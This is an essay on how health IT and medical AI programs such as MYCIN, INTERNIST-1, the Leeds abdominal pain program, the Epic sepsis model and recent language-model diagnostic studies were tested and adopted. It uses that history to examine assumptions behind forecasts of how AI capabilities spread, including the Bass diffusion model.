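# What the history of health IT adoption implies for forecasting which AI capabilities spread

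## The puzzle and the forecasting assumptions it tests

Health information technology (health IT) is the software that clinics and hospitals use to record, interpret and act on patient information. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s. Some of the programs they wrote in the 1970s were considered artificial intelligence (AI) at the time and performed as well as specialists. The later history of those programs is therefore relevant to forecasting which AI capabilities will spread, how fast, and with what result.

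MYCIN is the best-known case. The project began at Stanford University in the spring of 1972, according to the *Preface* to Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book about it. The program advised physicians on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. In a blinded comparison, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) found that it chose drugs for meningitis about as well as Stanford's own infectious-disease specialists. Yet no hospital ever used it routinely. The team had meant to test it on the wards but never did, according to the book's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*. They stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978, for reasons that another chapter, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, calls "mundane" and separate from the quality of its decisions. *Artificial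 Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987) reported that few programs of any kind, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians.

Much simpler software became routine over the same years. Computers began reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in clinical practice in the early 1970s, according to *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL*. By 2006 they were reading more than 100 million a year (*Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway*). These programs still make many mistakes. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared computer readings with a close human analysis of ECGs from 526 patients and found about 39% of the readings wrong. This result can't be compared directly with MYCIN's, because it counts errors in a reading, whereas Yu and colleagues had experts judge whether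 a prescription was acceptable. Still, physicians adopted ECG software, whose output they often have to correct, but not MYCIN, which performed about as well as specialists.

Electronic records spread too, though later. In 2004, 21% of US office-based physicians had them, according to *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* from ONC, the federal office that coordinates health IT. By 2024 the share was 95.0%, according to *NEHRS Results and Publications*, which reports a national survey run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

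### What the software does

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying stored rules or disease profiles to the facts of a case. MYCIN used rules, and a typical one states that if A and B hold, there is evidence for C. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the first chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, describes two main parts: a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. MYCIN's engine worked backwards from the goal. To find out about C, it looked up the rules that conclude C, then searched for rules that would establish A and B, and prompted the physician when it needed a fact about the patient. A consultation was therefore a typed interview in which the program determined the questions.

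Other expert systems stored a profile of each disease. Of these, Schwartz and colleagues discuss INTERNIST, a program for internal medicine, at greatest length. For each symptom or test result in a profile, these programs stored three numbers: how often it occurs in the disease, how strongly it should raise suspicion of the disease, and how much it matters clinically. The program scored each disease against the physician's findings and ranked the candidates.

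Clinical decision support is any software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a reminder about a particular patient. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support* lists alerts, guidelines, ready-made sets of orders for a given condition, and help with diagnosis. An expert system is an ambitious form of decision support, and an on-screen note that a patient is due for a vaccination is a modest one. The Stanford group that built MYCIN had been working on a modest form, a program that warned of dangerous drug combinations, and first planned a similar monitor for badly chosen antibiotics. They then realised that the monitor would need expertise in choosing antibiotics to recognise a bad choice. Building a program that interviewed the physician also let them postpone linking three separate Stanford computers.

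An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps notes, orders and results. ONC's *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* describes it as a digital version of the paper chart. It usually contains information such as diagnoses, prescriptions, X-ray images and billing details. An EHR doesn't have to give advice, but it matters to the history of programs that do, because decision support that runs inside an EHR can use the data already there, whereas MYCIN's users had to enter data by answering questions.

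### Four meanings of adoption

When people report that medicine has "adopted" one of these tools, they may mean any of four things. A tool is available when an organisation could obtain it. It is installed when the organisation has it and staff could use it. It is in use when staff apply it in a stated share of the cases where it could apply. Without that share, "used" could describe anything from one physician to a whole hospital. A tool has an effect when its use causes a measured change in care, time, cost or health.

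These can differ widely. Suppose a hospital has 300 physicians and an EHR whose vendor includes, at no extra charge, a program that proposes drug doses for patients with weak kidneys. The program is available to all of the vendor's customers. The hospital's technical staff switch it on, and a button appears on every physician's prescribing screen, so the program is installed for 100% of them.

Over the next year the physicians write 20,000 prescriptions to which the program could apply. They press the button for 400 of them, or 2%. For 300 of those, the program proposes the dose the physician already had in mind. For the other 100 it proposes a different dose, which the physician accepts 40 times. The program has therefore changed 40 of the 20,000 prescriptions, or 0.2%, and some of those changes will make no difference to the patient. A study of the hospital's patients would be very unlikely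 to detect any change in their health. But the managers would correctly tell a surveyor that the hospital has computerised dosing advice.

The same problem affects statistics on diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population of possible users. Researchers who study business software often separate diffusion across organisations from what happens inside each one after it first hears of the technology. A definition that E. Burton Swanson reproduces calls the second process assimilation. Fichman and Kemerer (1999) explain in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* why the distinction matters for forecasters. If firms buy a technology widely but deploy it sparsely, the curves of purchases and deployments diverge, and a forecaster who has only the purchase data can misjudge both how well the technology has done so far and its prospects.

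### The Bass model

Forecasters who want a curve rather than a general impression often use the Bass model, an equation that projects adoption from two rates, one for outside influence and one for imitation of earlier adopters. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested it on the sales of eleven household products and used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. In its simplest form,

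new adopters in a period = (p + qF)(1 − F)

where F is the share that has already adopted. The second bracket is the share that has not. The first bracket is the chance that any one of these remaining people or organisations adopts during the period. Part of that chance, p, is constant and stands for influences such as advertising. The other part, qF, grows as adopters accumulate and stands for word of mouth.

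If p = 0.01, q = 0.4 and F = 0.2, the first bracket is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.09, and the second is 0.8. Their product is 0.072, so another 7.2% of the population adopts in this period and the total rises from 20% to 27.2%. The next period adds 8.6 percentage points. The gains keep growing until roughly half the population has adopted, when they reach about 10.5 points a period, and then shrink because fewer non-adopters remain. Plotted over time, the total forms an S-shaped curve. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007) point out in *The Bass Model* that if p is larger than q, sales are instead highest at introduction and fall from then on, as they do for blockbuster films.

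The population in the formula includes only eventual adopters. A forecaster therefore needs a third number, the ceiling, which is very hard to estimate from early figures. The table shows two invented products in a market of 100 clinics. All 100 will eventually adopt the first product (p = 0.01, q = 0.40), but only 40 will ever adopt the second (p = 0.025, q = 0.44).

| Clinics that have adopted by | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 10 | In the end |
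|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 47 | 100 |
| Second product | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 32 | 40 |

For four years nobody could tell the two apart, even with perfect data. Lilien and colleagues therefore advise forecasters to estimate the ceiling separately, for instance by asking potential buyers about their intentions, and they call for at least four observations before fitting the curve statistically. In *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians*, Ford, Menachemi and Phillips (2006) projected the spread of EHRs through small US practices from only three yearly estimates, for 2001 to 2003.

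A forecaster with no sales figures can borrow p and q from a similar product, but this introduces what Lilien and colleagues call a "success bias". The published values come almost entirely from products that sold, so a forecaster who borrows them has already assumed that the new product will succeed. Little is known about the sales patterns of failures, and MYCIN, which never reached a ward, has no sales pattern to study.

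The equation treats adoption as a single yes-or-no event that nobody reverses. This fits a family buying a television for its own use reasonably well, but it poorly describes a hospital where managers buy the software and physicians decide each day whether to open it. The basic equation also holds p and q fixed and has no term for a change in price or law. Bass and two co-authors later added a multiplier for price and advertising, but a forecaster can use it only by guessing how those will change.

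### Five assumptions, and what could test them

Getting from "an AI system can do this task" to "this much will change by that year" takes several steps. Five assumptions would supply them, and each sounds reasonable by itself:

1. A tool that matches experts will be taken up.
2. Early adoption figures fix the later curve.
3. Installed means used.
4. Use brings benefit.
5. AI capabilities spread at roughly one speed.

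Testing the first assumption requires both accuracy tests and project histories. In an accuracy test, researchers give a program and a group of specialists the same cases and have judges compare the answers. This can establish that a program matches experts, but not whether people will adopt it. MYCIN's evaluators knew this, and Yu and colleagues listed acceptability to physicians, effect on care, cost and legal implications as open questions. Project histories describe what happened to the accurate programs and why. The builders usually wrote these histories, about a small number of famous projects, so they are more useful for identifying obstacles than for estimating how common each one was.

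Repeated national surveys produce the adoption curves that the second assumption is about. They also allow a direct check on the fifth, since surveyors who ask the same hospitals about several functions in the same year can see whether those functions spread together. Surveys mostly measure installation, however, so the better source for the third assumption is software logs of how often staff opened a tool or dismissed its warnings. These logs record clicks exactly, but they do not show whether the physician read the advice or what happened to the patient afterwards.

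Changes in payment and law are natural experiments on the second assumption. If a government starts paying for a technology and adoption jumps above its earlier path, the early figures did not determine later adoption. It is hard to show that the payment caused the jump, because other things change in the same years. The best evidence comes from comparing organisations that qualified for the money with similar ones that did not.

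Only controlled studies, which compare care with and without a tool, can test whether using the tool helps. Many cover one tool in one or two institutions, sometimes the ones that built it, so a good result may not hold elsewhere.

Past forecasts about computers in medicine test the assumptions together, because each forecast that named a date can be compared with what had happened by then. A single correct forecast proves little, since a forecaster can be right by luck, or right that systems would be installed but wrong about everything that was supposed to follow.

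## Accuracy tests against experts

Researchers have tested medical programs against specialists since the early 1970s, and neither good nor bad results have reliably predicted how far a program spread. This gives little support to the idea that medicine takes up tools that match experts. MYCIN is a useful first example because its builders described both its reasoning and its test in detail.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

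MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe (1976) works through one that helps to identify a bacterium. If the organism is Gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped, and aerobic (it grows in oxygen), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The expert who supplied the rule chose the 0.8, which is a certainty factor on a scale from −1 to +1. A value of +1 means the conclusion is certain, −1 means the evidence has ruled it out, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence for and against it balances.

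Facts about the patient have certainty factors too. If a physician simply typed an answer, MYCIN stored it as 1. An unsure physician could add a number out of ten, so "rod (8)" became 0.8. In Shortliffe's example the program holds "Gram-negative" at 1.0, "rod-shaped" at 0.8 and "aerobic" at 0.6. It takes the lowest of these as its confidence that all three conditions hold, and multiplies that by the rule's own factor:

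0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

MYCIN therefore records Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.48. If the certainty of any condition had been 0.2 or lower, the program would have treated that condition as false and not applied the rule.

If another rule supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined the two positive factors X and Y as X + Y(1 − X), so a second rule worth 0.40 would raise 0.48 to about 0.69. The total approaches 1 quickly when many weak rules agree. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, lists this among the method's limitations. In the early version, one contrary rule could also outweigh any number of favourable ones. If eight or nine rules gave a conclusion support of 0.999 and a single rule counted 0.8 against it, the result was 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold, and MYCIN would ignore the conclusion. The team changed the formula in about 1977, and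 the new version gave roughly 0.99 for the same evidence.

Certainty factors were not probabilities. The rule about burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because this bacterium often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the rule's factor reflected the danger of missing the organism as well as the chance of finding it. This made sense because MYCIN's final output was a prescription. It also meant that the natural way to test the program was to have experts judge its prescriptions.

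### The blinded test

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases of meningitis from a county hospital affiliated with Stanford, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a fellow (a physician in advanced specialist training), a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. The human prescribers could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

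Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, rated the 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if a judge considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to five or more of the eight judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
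|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings out of 80 separated it from the best faculty member. The 80 ratings covered only ten patients, so they are much less informative than ratings of 80 separate patients would be. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, which is plausible from the student's score alone. It's safer to conclude that MYCIN equalled the specialists than that it beat them.

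The 65% looks low mainly because the judges disagreed. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges would have done. The other four wanted to add a second drug and marked the prescription unacceptable. Yu and colleagues thought that more routine cases would have produced more agreement. They also noted that MYCIN prescribed drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the physicians who had treated these patients never missed a treatable cause, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

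This was a careful test, arguably better designed than many later ones, and MYCIN passed it. The program still never reached a ward.

### The Leeds program and its falling accuracy

MYCIN's test used paper cases, but F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues tested a program on patients as they arrived. The program diagnosed the cause of sudden abdominal pain, for which doctors often have to decide whether the patient has appendicitis and needs an operation.

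The program used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. It started from how common each disease was among earlier patients and multiplied that by how often each of the new patient's findings occurred in the disease. In the Leeds trial, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had "non-specific" pain, for which doctors found no serious cause. Suppose a symptom occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of those with non-specific pain. For a patient with the symptom, appendicitis scores 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.168 and non-specific pain scores 0.49 × 0.15 = 0.074, so appendicitis is more than twice as likely as non-specific pain. The program repeated this for every finding and every disease on its list.

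Between January and December 1971, de Dombal's team entered findings from 304 patients into the program and kept its answers from the surgeons. The program's top diagnosis was right in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. Senior clinicians wrongly suspected appendicitis in 27 patients with non-specific pain, while the program made that error in six. The team counted the program as wrong for eight patients whose diseases were not on its list.

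The program was much less accurate elsewhere. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, reported a trial in eight British centres with 16,737 patients. Where doctors used the program and the team knew its answer, its top diagnosis was right in 68.2% of cases. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, found the program between 48% and 59% accurate in 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, while clinicians were right 65% of the time. He concluded that programs of this type had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

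The program's accuracy may have fallen partly because the findings entered into it were less reliable. In the original trial, registrars, who were surgeons with several years' experience, examined the patients. Adams and colleagues studied more junior doctors and gave this as the reason their results fell short of those from Leeds. The mix of patients may also have differed. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who had read only the 1972 result would have overestimated the program's accuracy in ordinary hospitals by more than 20 percentage points.

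Doctors nevertheless became more accurate when they had the program. In the eight-centre trial, the first doctor to see the patient was right 45.6% of the time before it arrived and 65.3% afterwards. Some of this gain had little to do with computing. The doctors had to record their findings on a structured form, and in the group that had the form without the computer, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With both, it reached 64.8%. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a separate review, Sutton (1989) wrote that the technique was by then "little used" and argued that future work should concentrate on the forms and on giving doctors feedback about their results. His conclusion seems too strong, since accuracy was about eight points higher with the computer than with the form alone, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

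### Programs for all of internal medicine

The Leeds program only had to choose among a handful of diseases, while INTERNIST-1 covered most of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller et al., 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 famously hard cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, an invited expert, the discussant, reasons through a patient's history before a pathologist reveals the answer. Of the 43 confirmed diagnoses in these cases, INTERNIST-1 made 25, the patients' own clinicians made 28, and the discussants made 35.

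The program had therefore done nearly as well as physicians at a leading teaching hospital, on cases that editors had chosen for their difficulty. Its developers still judged it too unreliable for clinical use. It had faults that a forecaster couldn't have seen from the scores alone: it couldn't reason about anatomy or the order of events, it sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong cause, and it couldn't explain its conclusions.

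Twelve years later, *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster, Shugerman and colleagues, 1994) compared Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, the last of which grew out of INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered each case into each program using its developer's vocabulary, and the program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

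The correct diagnosis was on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a list were relevant, and the lists included fewer than half of those that the experts had originally considered reasonable. The programs also added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had overlooked but agreed were relevant. They could therefore remind a physician of other possibilities, if the physician had time to discard the bad suggestions, but they could not replace the physician's own list. Their accuracy gave much less reason to expect wide use than MYCIN's had.

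### A weak model in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic sepsis model is the opposite case. Epic is one of the largest sellers of EHRs in the United States, and its model uses a patient's record to estimate whether the patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

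Wong and colleagues applied Epic's sepsis model to 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which about 7% involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. They found an area of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's own documents.

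Each hospital sets a score above which the software alerts staff. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients, so an alert added little information. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all those with the condition, who had not already received timely antibiotics. Epic responded that the study had omitted the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on.

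In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on clinicians' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. An order for antibiotics shows that a clinician already suspects infection. A second Michigan group, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, studied how much the model relied on such signs in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using patient data from before the overhaul. When they counted only the scores from before clinicians had begun to act, the model did no better than chance, which meant that much of its apparent accuracy had come from picking up on what clinicians were already doing.

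Accuracy can't explain why so many hospitals installed the sepsis model. More likely, they installed it because it came with software they already had and required no typing. MYCIN needed a separate computer session and a long series of answers. The sepsis model shows that a tool doesn't have to be accurate to be widely installed, but it may still have to be accurate to be widely used.

### Language models

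Large language models have since done far better on the same kinds of test. In 2025, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, by Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google, tested a model on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* series that had supplied the 19 cases used to test INTERNIST-1. The model's ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for clinicians working alone. Clinicians with internet search and other ordinary resources reached 44.4%, and those who also had the model reached 51.7%. The model therefore improved clinicians' lists, but they would have scored higher by using its list unchanged.

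Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft made the task more realistic in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, also from 2025. They turned 304 cases from the series into exercises in which the diagnostician sees a short opening description and must ask questions and order tests, each at a price. A system built around OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly, and 85.5% when the researchers allowed it to spend more. Twenty-one practising physicians averaged 20%. The gap would be smaller on a ward, because the physicians were generalists and the rules barred them from using search engines, books and colleagues, a restriction that the people tested against MYCIN had not faced.

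*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published by Tao Tu and colleagues in 2025, tested Google's AMIE, a language model trained for medical conversation, in simulated consultations rather than on written cases. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and exchanged typed messages with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians. AMIE diagnosed more accurately, and specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation. Physicians don't usually work by typing to strangers, which probably lowered their scores.

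Physicians do not always gain from having such a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 plus their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The two groups scored 76% and 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points above the physicians without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 made little use of its better answers. In a 2025 trial of treatment and follow-up decisions with 92 physicians, Goh's group found that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

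None of these five studies measured uptake. The researchers recruited the physicians, supplied the model and chose the cases, so nobody had to decide whether the model was worth the trouble of opening. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Robert Korom and colleagues, comes closer. It covers 39,849 visits in 2025 to 15 clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health. An OpenAI model read the clinician's notes in the background and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool.

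Korom and colleagues also tracked how often a visit ended with the signal still red. By the main part of the study, this happened in about 20% of visits with the tool and about 40% of visits without it, where the software made its assessments but kept them hidden. Clinicians were therefore responding to the warnings. But Penda's management had installed the tool and coached staff to use it, and one company's decision is weak evidence of how many others will do the same.

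Stronger models have since replaced all the ones tested in these studies, so the accuracy figures are probably too low for the systems of late 2026. Accuracy may no longer be what limits use, which makes the gap between accuracy and uptake more important to a forecaster.

### What the tests leave out

Someone has to enter the data a program needs, and in accuracy tests this work is usually done beforehand. MYCIN's evaluators worked from summaries that had already been compiled. In the eight-centre abdominal pain trial, doctors had real patients waiting. Of the cases where the trial design called for the program to be run, doctors ran it themselves in 44.5% and research assistants ran it in another 29.6%. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey afterwards, 30% said the system took too much time when they were busy. A hospital without research assistants would presumably have used it much less.

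Accuracy also depends on who enters the data. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) showed this with members of the public. The language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full text of ten medical scenarios. The researchers then gave scenarios to 1,298 people, some of whom asked the same models for help in their own words, while a control group used any other source. Those with a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. They often left out details that mattered, and did not always recognise the right suggestion when the model made it. Physicians would leave out less, but the Leeds program's results suggest that they have this problem too.

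Researchers also tend to choose hard cases, for good reasons. Yu and colleagues, for example, argued that ten consecutive meningitis patients might not have fully tested either MYCIN or the specialists. But physicians spend most of their day on other cases, which makes the results harder to use in forecasting. If a program is much better than physicians on one patient in a hundred, and they can't tell in advance which one, they must consult it for all hundred to benefit once. De Dombal's team expected its program to be of practical value in only a small percentage of cases, even though it had just beaten senior surgeons by 12 points.

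Accuracy tests also don't show whether physicians want advice on the question being tested. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, found it curious that MYCIN's builders had chosen diagnosis, since many patients already have an established diagnosis or need only a specific test. He cited a study of physicians who could search the medical literature online while caring for patients, in which 6% of queries concerned diagnosis and 41% concerned the choice of treatment. This criticism is a little unfair to MYCIN, which did recommend treatment, but it applies to INTERNIST-1 and to most of the recent tests of language models. Physicians may also ask fewer diagnostic questions than they should, because someone who is confidently wrong sees no reason to look anything up. If so, a tool that runs only when asked will miss the patients it could help most, and one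 that runs automatically, as Penda's does, has an advantage.

Finally, good advice may make little difference. Wyatt described ACORN, an expert system that advised emergency staff about patients with chest pain. The hospital's long delays turned out to come mainly from a shortage of beds in the cardiac unit, so better decisions in the emergency room hardly helped. He also cited a review of controlled trials in which one of five diagnostic programs improved what clinicians did, compared with 33 of 45 programs that advised on treatment or prevention. Five trials are too few for a reliable rate, but they don't support the idea that accurate diagnosis alone improves practice.

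### How far an accuracy result should move a forecast

The history can't show precisely how well accuracy tests against experts predict adoption, because nobody kept a list of every medical program with its test results and later use. The famous cases are a biased sample, since people remember MYCIN partly because it did so well in tests and then never entered routine clinical use. A forecaster can still work out what a given belief about accuracy tests would imply for adoption.

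Suppose that, before seeing any test, a forecaster gives a new diagnostic tool a 10% chance of routine use within ten years, or odds of 1 to 9. The tool then matches specialists on written cases. The forecaster should multiply the odds by the ratio of how often tools that later spread pass such a test to how often tools that never spread pass it. If the ratio is two, the odds become 2 to 9 and the probability rises to 18%. If it is five, the probability rises to 36%. Programs such as MYCIN and the one in the first Leeds trial passed but did not spread, and tools such as ECG software and the Epic model spread despite frequent errors, so a ratio of five is hard to defend. Two seems generous enough, so an accuracy result alone should leave this forecaster below 20%.

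Accuracy results deserve more weight when the test takes place in hospitals that had no part in building the tool, with ordinary staff entering the data on consecutive patients. Such a test would have exposed the weakness of the Leeds program before anyone bought it on the strength of its 91.8% accuracy. But even these results mostly show whether a tool would work if people used it. To estimate whether they will use it, a forecaster also needs to know how much extra work it creates for physicians and who has a reason to pay for it.

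## Project histories: diagnostic systems that stalled and routine tools that spread

By 1978 MYCIN was fully working, and trying it with patients on a ward would have taken little further effort. Its builders decided against a trial because they expected physicians to reject the program, and they explained why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Most of their reasons concern extra work, unsuitable machines and a shortage of people and money, none of which had affected MYCIN's score in the blinded test.

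### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

The MYCIN team had good evidence from prescribing data that physicians often chose antibiotics badly. But most physicians seemed satisfied with their own choices, so the team doubted that they would seek advice.

Using MYCIN would also have taken time. A physician considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. The program ran on SUMEX, a computer shared by medical AI researchers in several cities. When SUMEX was busy, the program paused between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

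To get around this, the team considered linking SUMEX to the laboratory computers, but they lacked the resources, and a research machine would still have been too unreliable for a hospital. They also considered giving MYCIN its own computer, but the program was very large for the hardware of the time, and moving it would probably have meant rewriting it in another programming language. They had seen how much work this took colleagues who had just rewritten a chemistry program. They thought the effort made sense only for a program that many people would use, and they did not expect many people to use MYCIN in its existing form.

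The project was also running short of people and money. The program needed to cover more kinds of infection just as its two infectious-disease experts, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford. Funders were reluctant to pay for more medical rules in a program that was already large and competent. The computer scientists had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and preferred to fix them in a new system. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes how the project's medical and AI goals had competed for resources from the start. Running a dependable service on a ward would have served the medical goals but offered little new to a computer science department.

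The MYCIN team's theory of why physicians had rejected earlier advice programs was incomplete. Through the 1970s, they believed the main reason was that those programs could not explain their reasoning. In 1980 they surveyed physicians who had attended a Stanford tutorial on medical AI and a comparison group from the surrounding area. The physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement, although they also cared about ease of use and access. MYCIN could already explain its advice, and its builders still judged it unacceptable. A forecaster who relied on the top answer in that survey would have been too optimistic about MYCIN.

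MYCIN's knowledge became outdated soon after work on it stopped. Within five years, drug companies had introduced third-generation cephalosporins, a new group of antibiotics that changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN had no rules for them. A hospital that had installed the 1978 version would have needed specialists to keep revising it, and no test of the program's accuracy measured that work.

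### ONCOCIN and the limits of a good fit

The Stanford group chose its next medical problem with these obstacles in mind. ONCOCIN, which entered Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981, advised physicians on chemotherapy for patients in clinical trials. Each trial has a protocol, a document that specifies the drugs, doses and tests and how to change them if the patient reacts badly, so much of the knowledge the program needed was already on paper. Physicians were also already recording most of the data on a form, called a flow sheet, that they had to fill in at every visit.

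ONCOCIN replaced the paper flow sheet with one on a screen. After examining a patient, the physician entered blood counts and other findings at a terminal in the clinic. A separate part of the program worked out the treatment at the same time and had usually finished by the time the physician had entered the data. The physician could accept or change the recommendation. The whole process took 5 to 7 minutes, and physicians learned to use the system in one 30-minute training session.

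The group spent almost two years designing the program before any physician used it. They studied how information moved through the clinic, hired an industrial engineer, and kept showing mock-ups to people with little computer experience until everyone was satisfied. The keypad had only 21 keys, with the numbers arranged like those on a push-button telephone. Unlike MYCIN, the program let physicians enter data in any order and leave most items blank.

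The first version still annoyed physicians by interrupting them for extra information. It also required them to give a reason for every change of dose, even when they had only rounded to a convenient pill size. The group corrected both faults. Then some physicians asked whether the program could print a progress note for the visit, which required no medical reasoning. When it did, they immediately found the system more attractive, because they no longer had to spend time dictating the note at every visit.

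ONCOCIN fitted into physicians' work but did not spread, so that fit was not enough. In 1984 its builders expected it to be fully part of the Stanford clinic within a few years and planned to send it to other sites afterwards. In June 1988 the annual report of SUMEX-AIM, the federally funded Stanford centre that ran the shared computer, still listed dissemination as one of the aims.

According to the next year's SUMEX-AIM report, the group had shut down the original version of ONCOCIN in 1985 and put a complete rewrite into the clinic in 1986. The new system was stable, and the group had entered 35 protocols. But it ran on Xerox workstations designed for AI programming, and nobody planned to make these machines faster, cheaper or easier to connect to other systems. The group had concluded that it could not distribute ONCOCIN on them. It was trying to move the program to Apple computers, which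 meant rewriting the whole user interface. For the previous two years it had put most of its effort into studying the clinic version's limitations and making the methods work outside cancer care.

The group sent copies to the University of Pittsburgh and the National Library of Medicine, but there is no sign that physicians outside Stanford ever used ONCOCIN routinely. Very few hospitals owned a machine that could run it, so the lack of use isn't evidence that physicians disliked it. The Stanford clinic also had help that other clinics would have lacked. A data manager trained the physicians, kept the records up to date and was on hand whenever the system was running, and the builders considered this job crucial. Programmers were also nearby to make changes. Other hospitals would have needed a product they could buy, run on ordinary equipment and get repaired, and no company was selling one.

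The group's tool for building such programs, Protégé, did spread, though mainly among other researchers. It grew out of the work on entering cancer protocols. Edward Shortliffe said it had a "remarkable worldwide impact" in a 2007 discussion written up in *The coming of age of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Patel, Shortliffe and colleagues, 2008).

Hospitals eventually computerised the task that ONCOCIN performed. City of Hope, a US cancer organisation with sites in several states, now orders chemotherapy through protocols built into its Epic record system and takes treatment guidance from a separate commercial product, according to *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support*. City of Hope appointed a medical director to work with a pharmacist on keeping the protocols current, so people still have to maintain the medical knowledge. Unlike in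 the 1980s, the protocols come inside software the hospital needs anyway.

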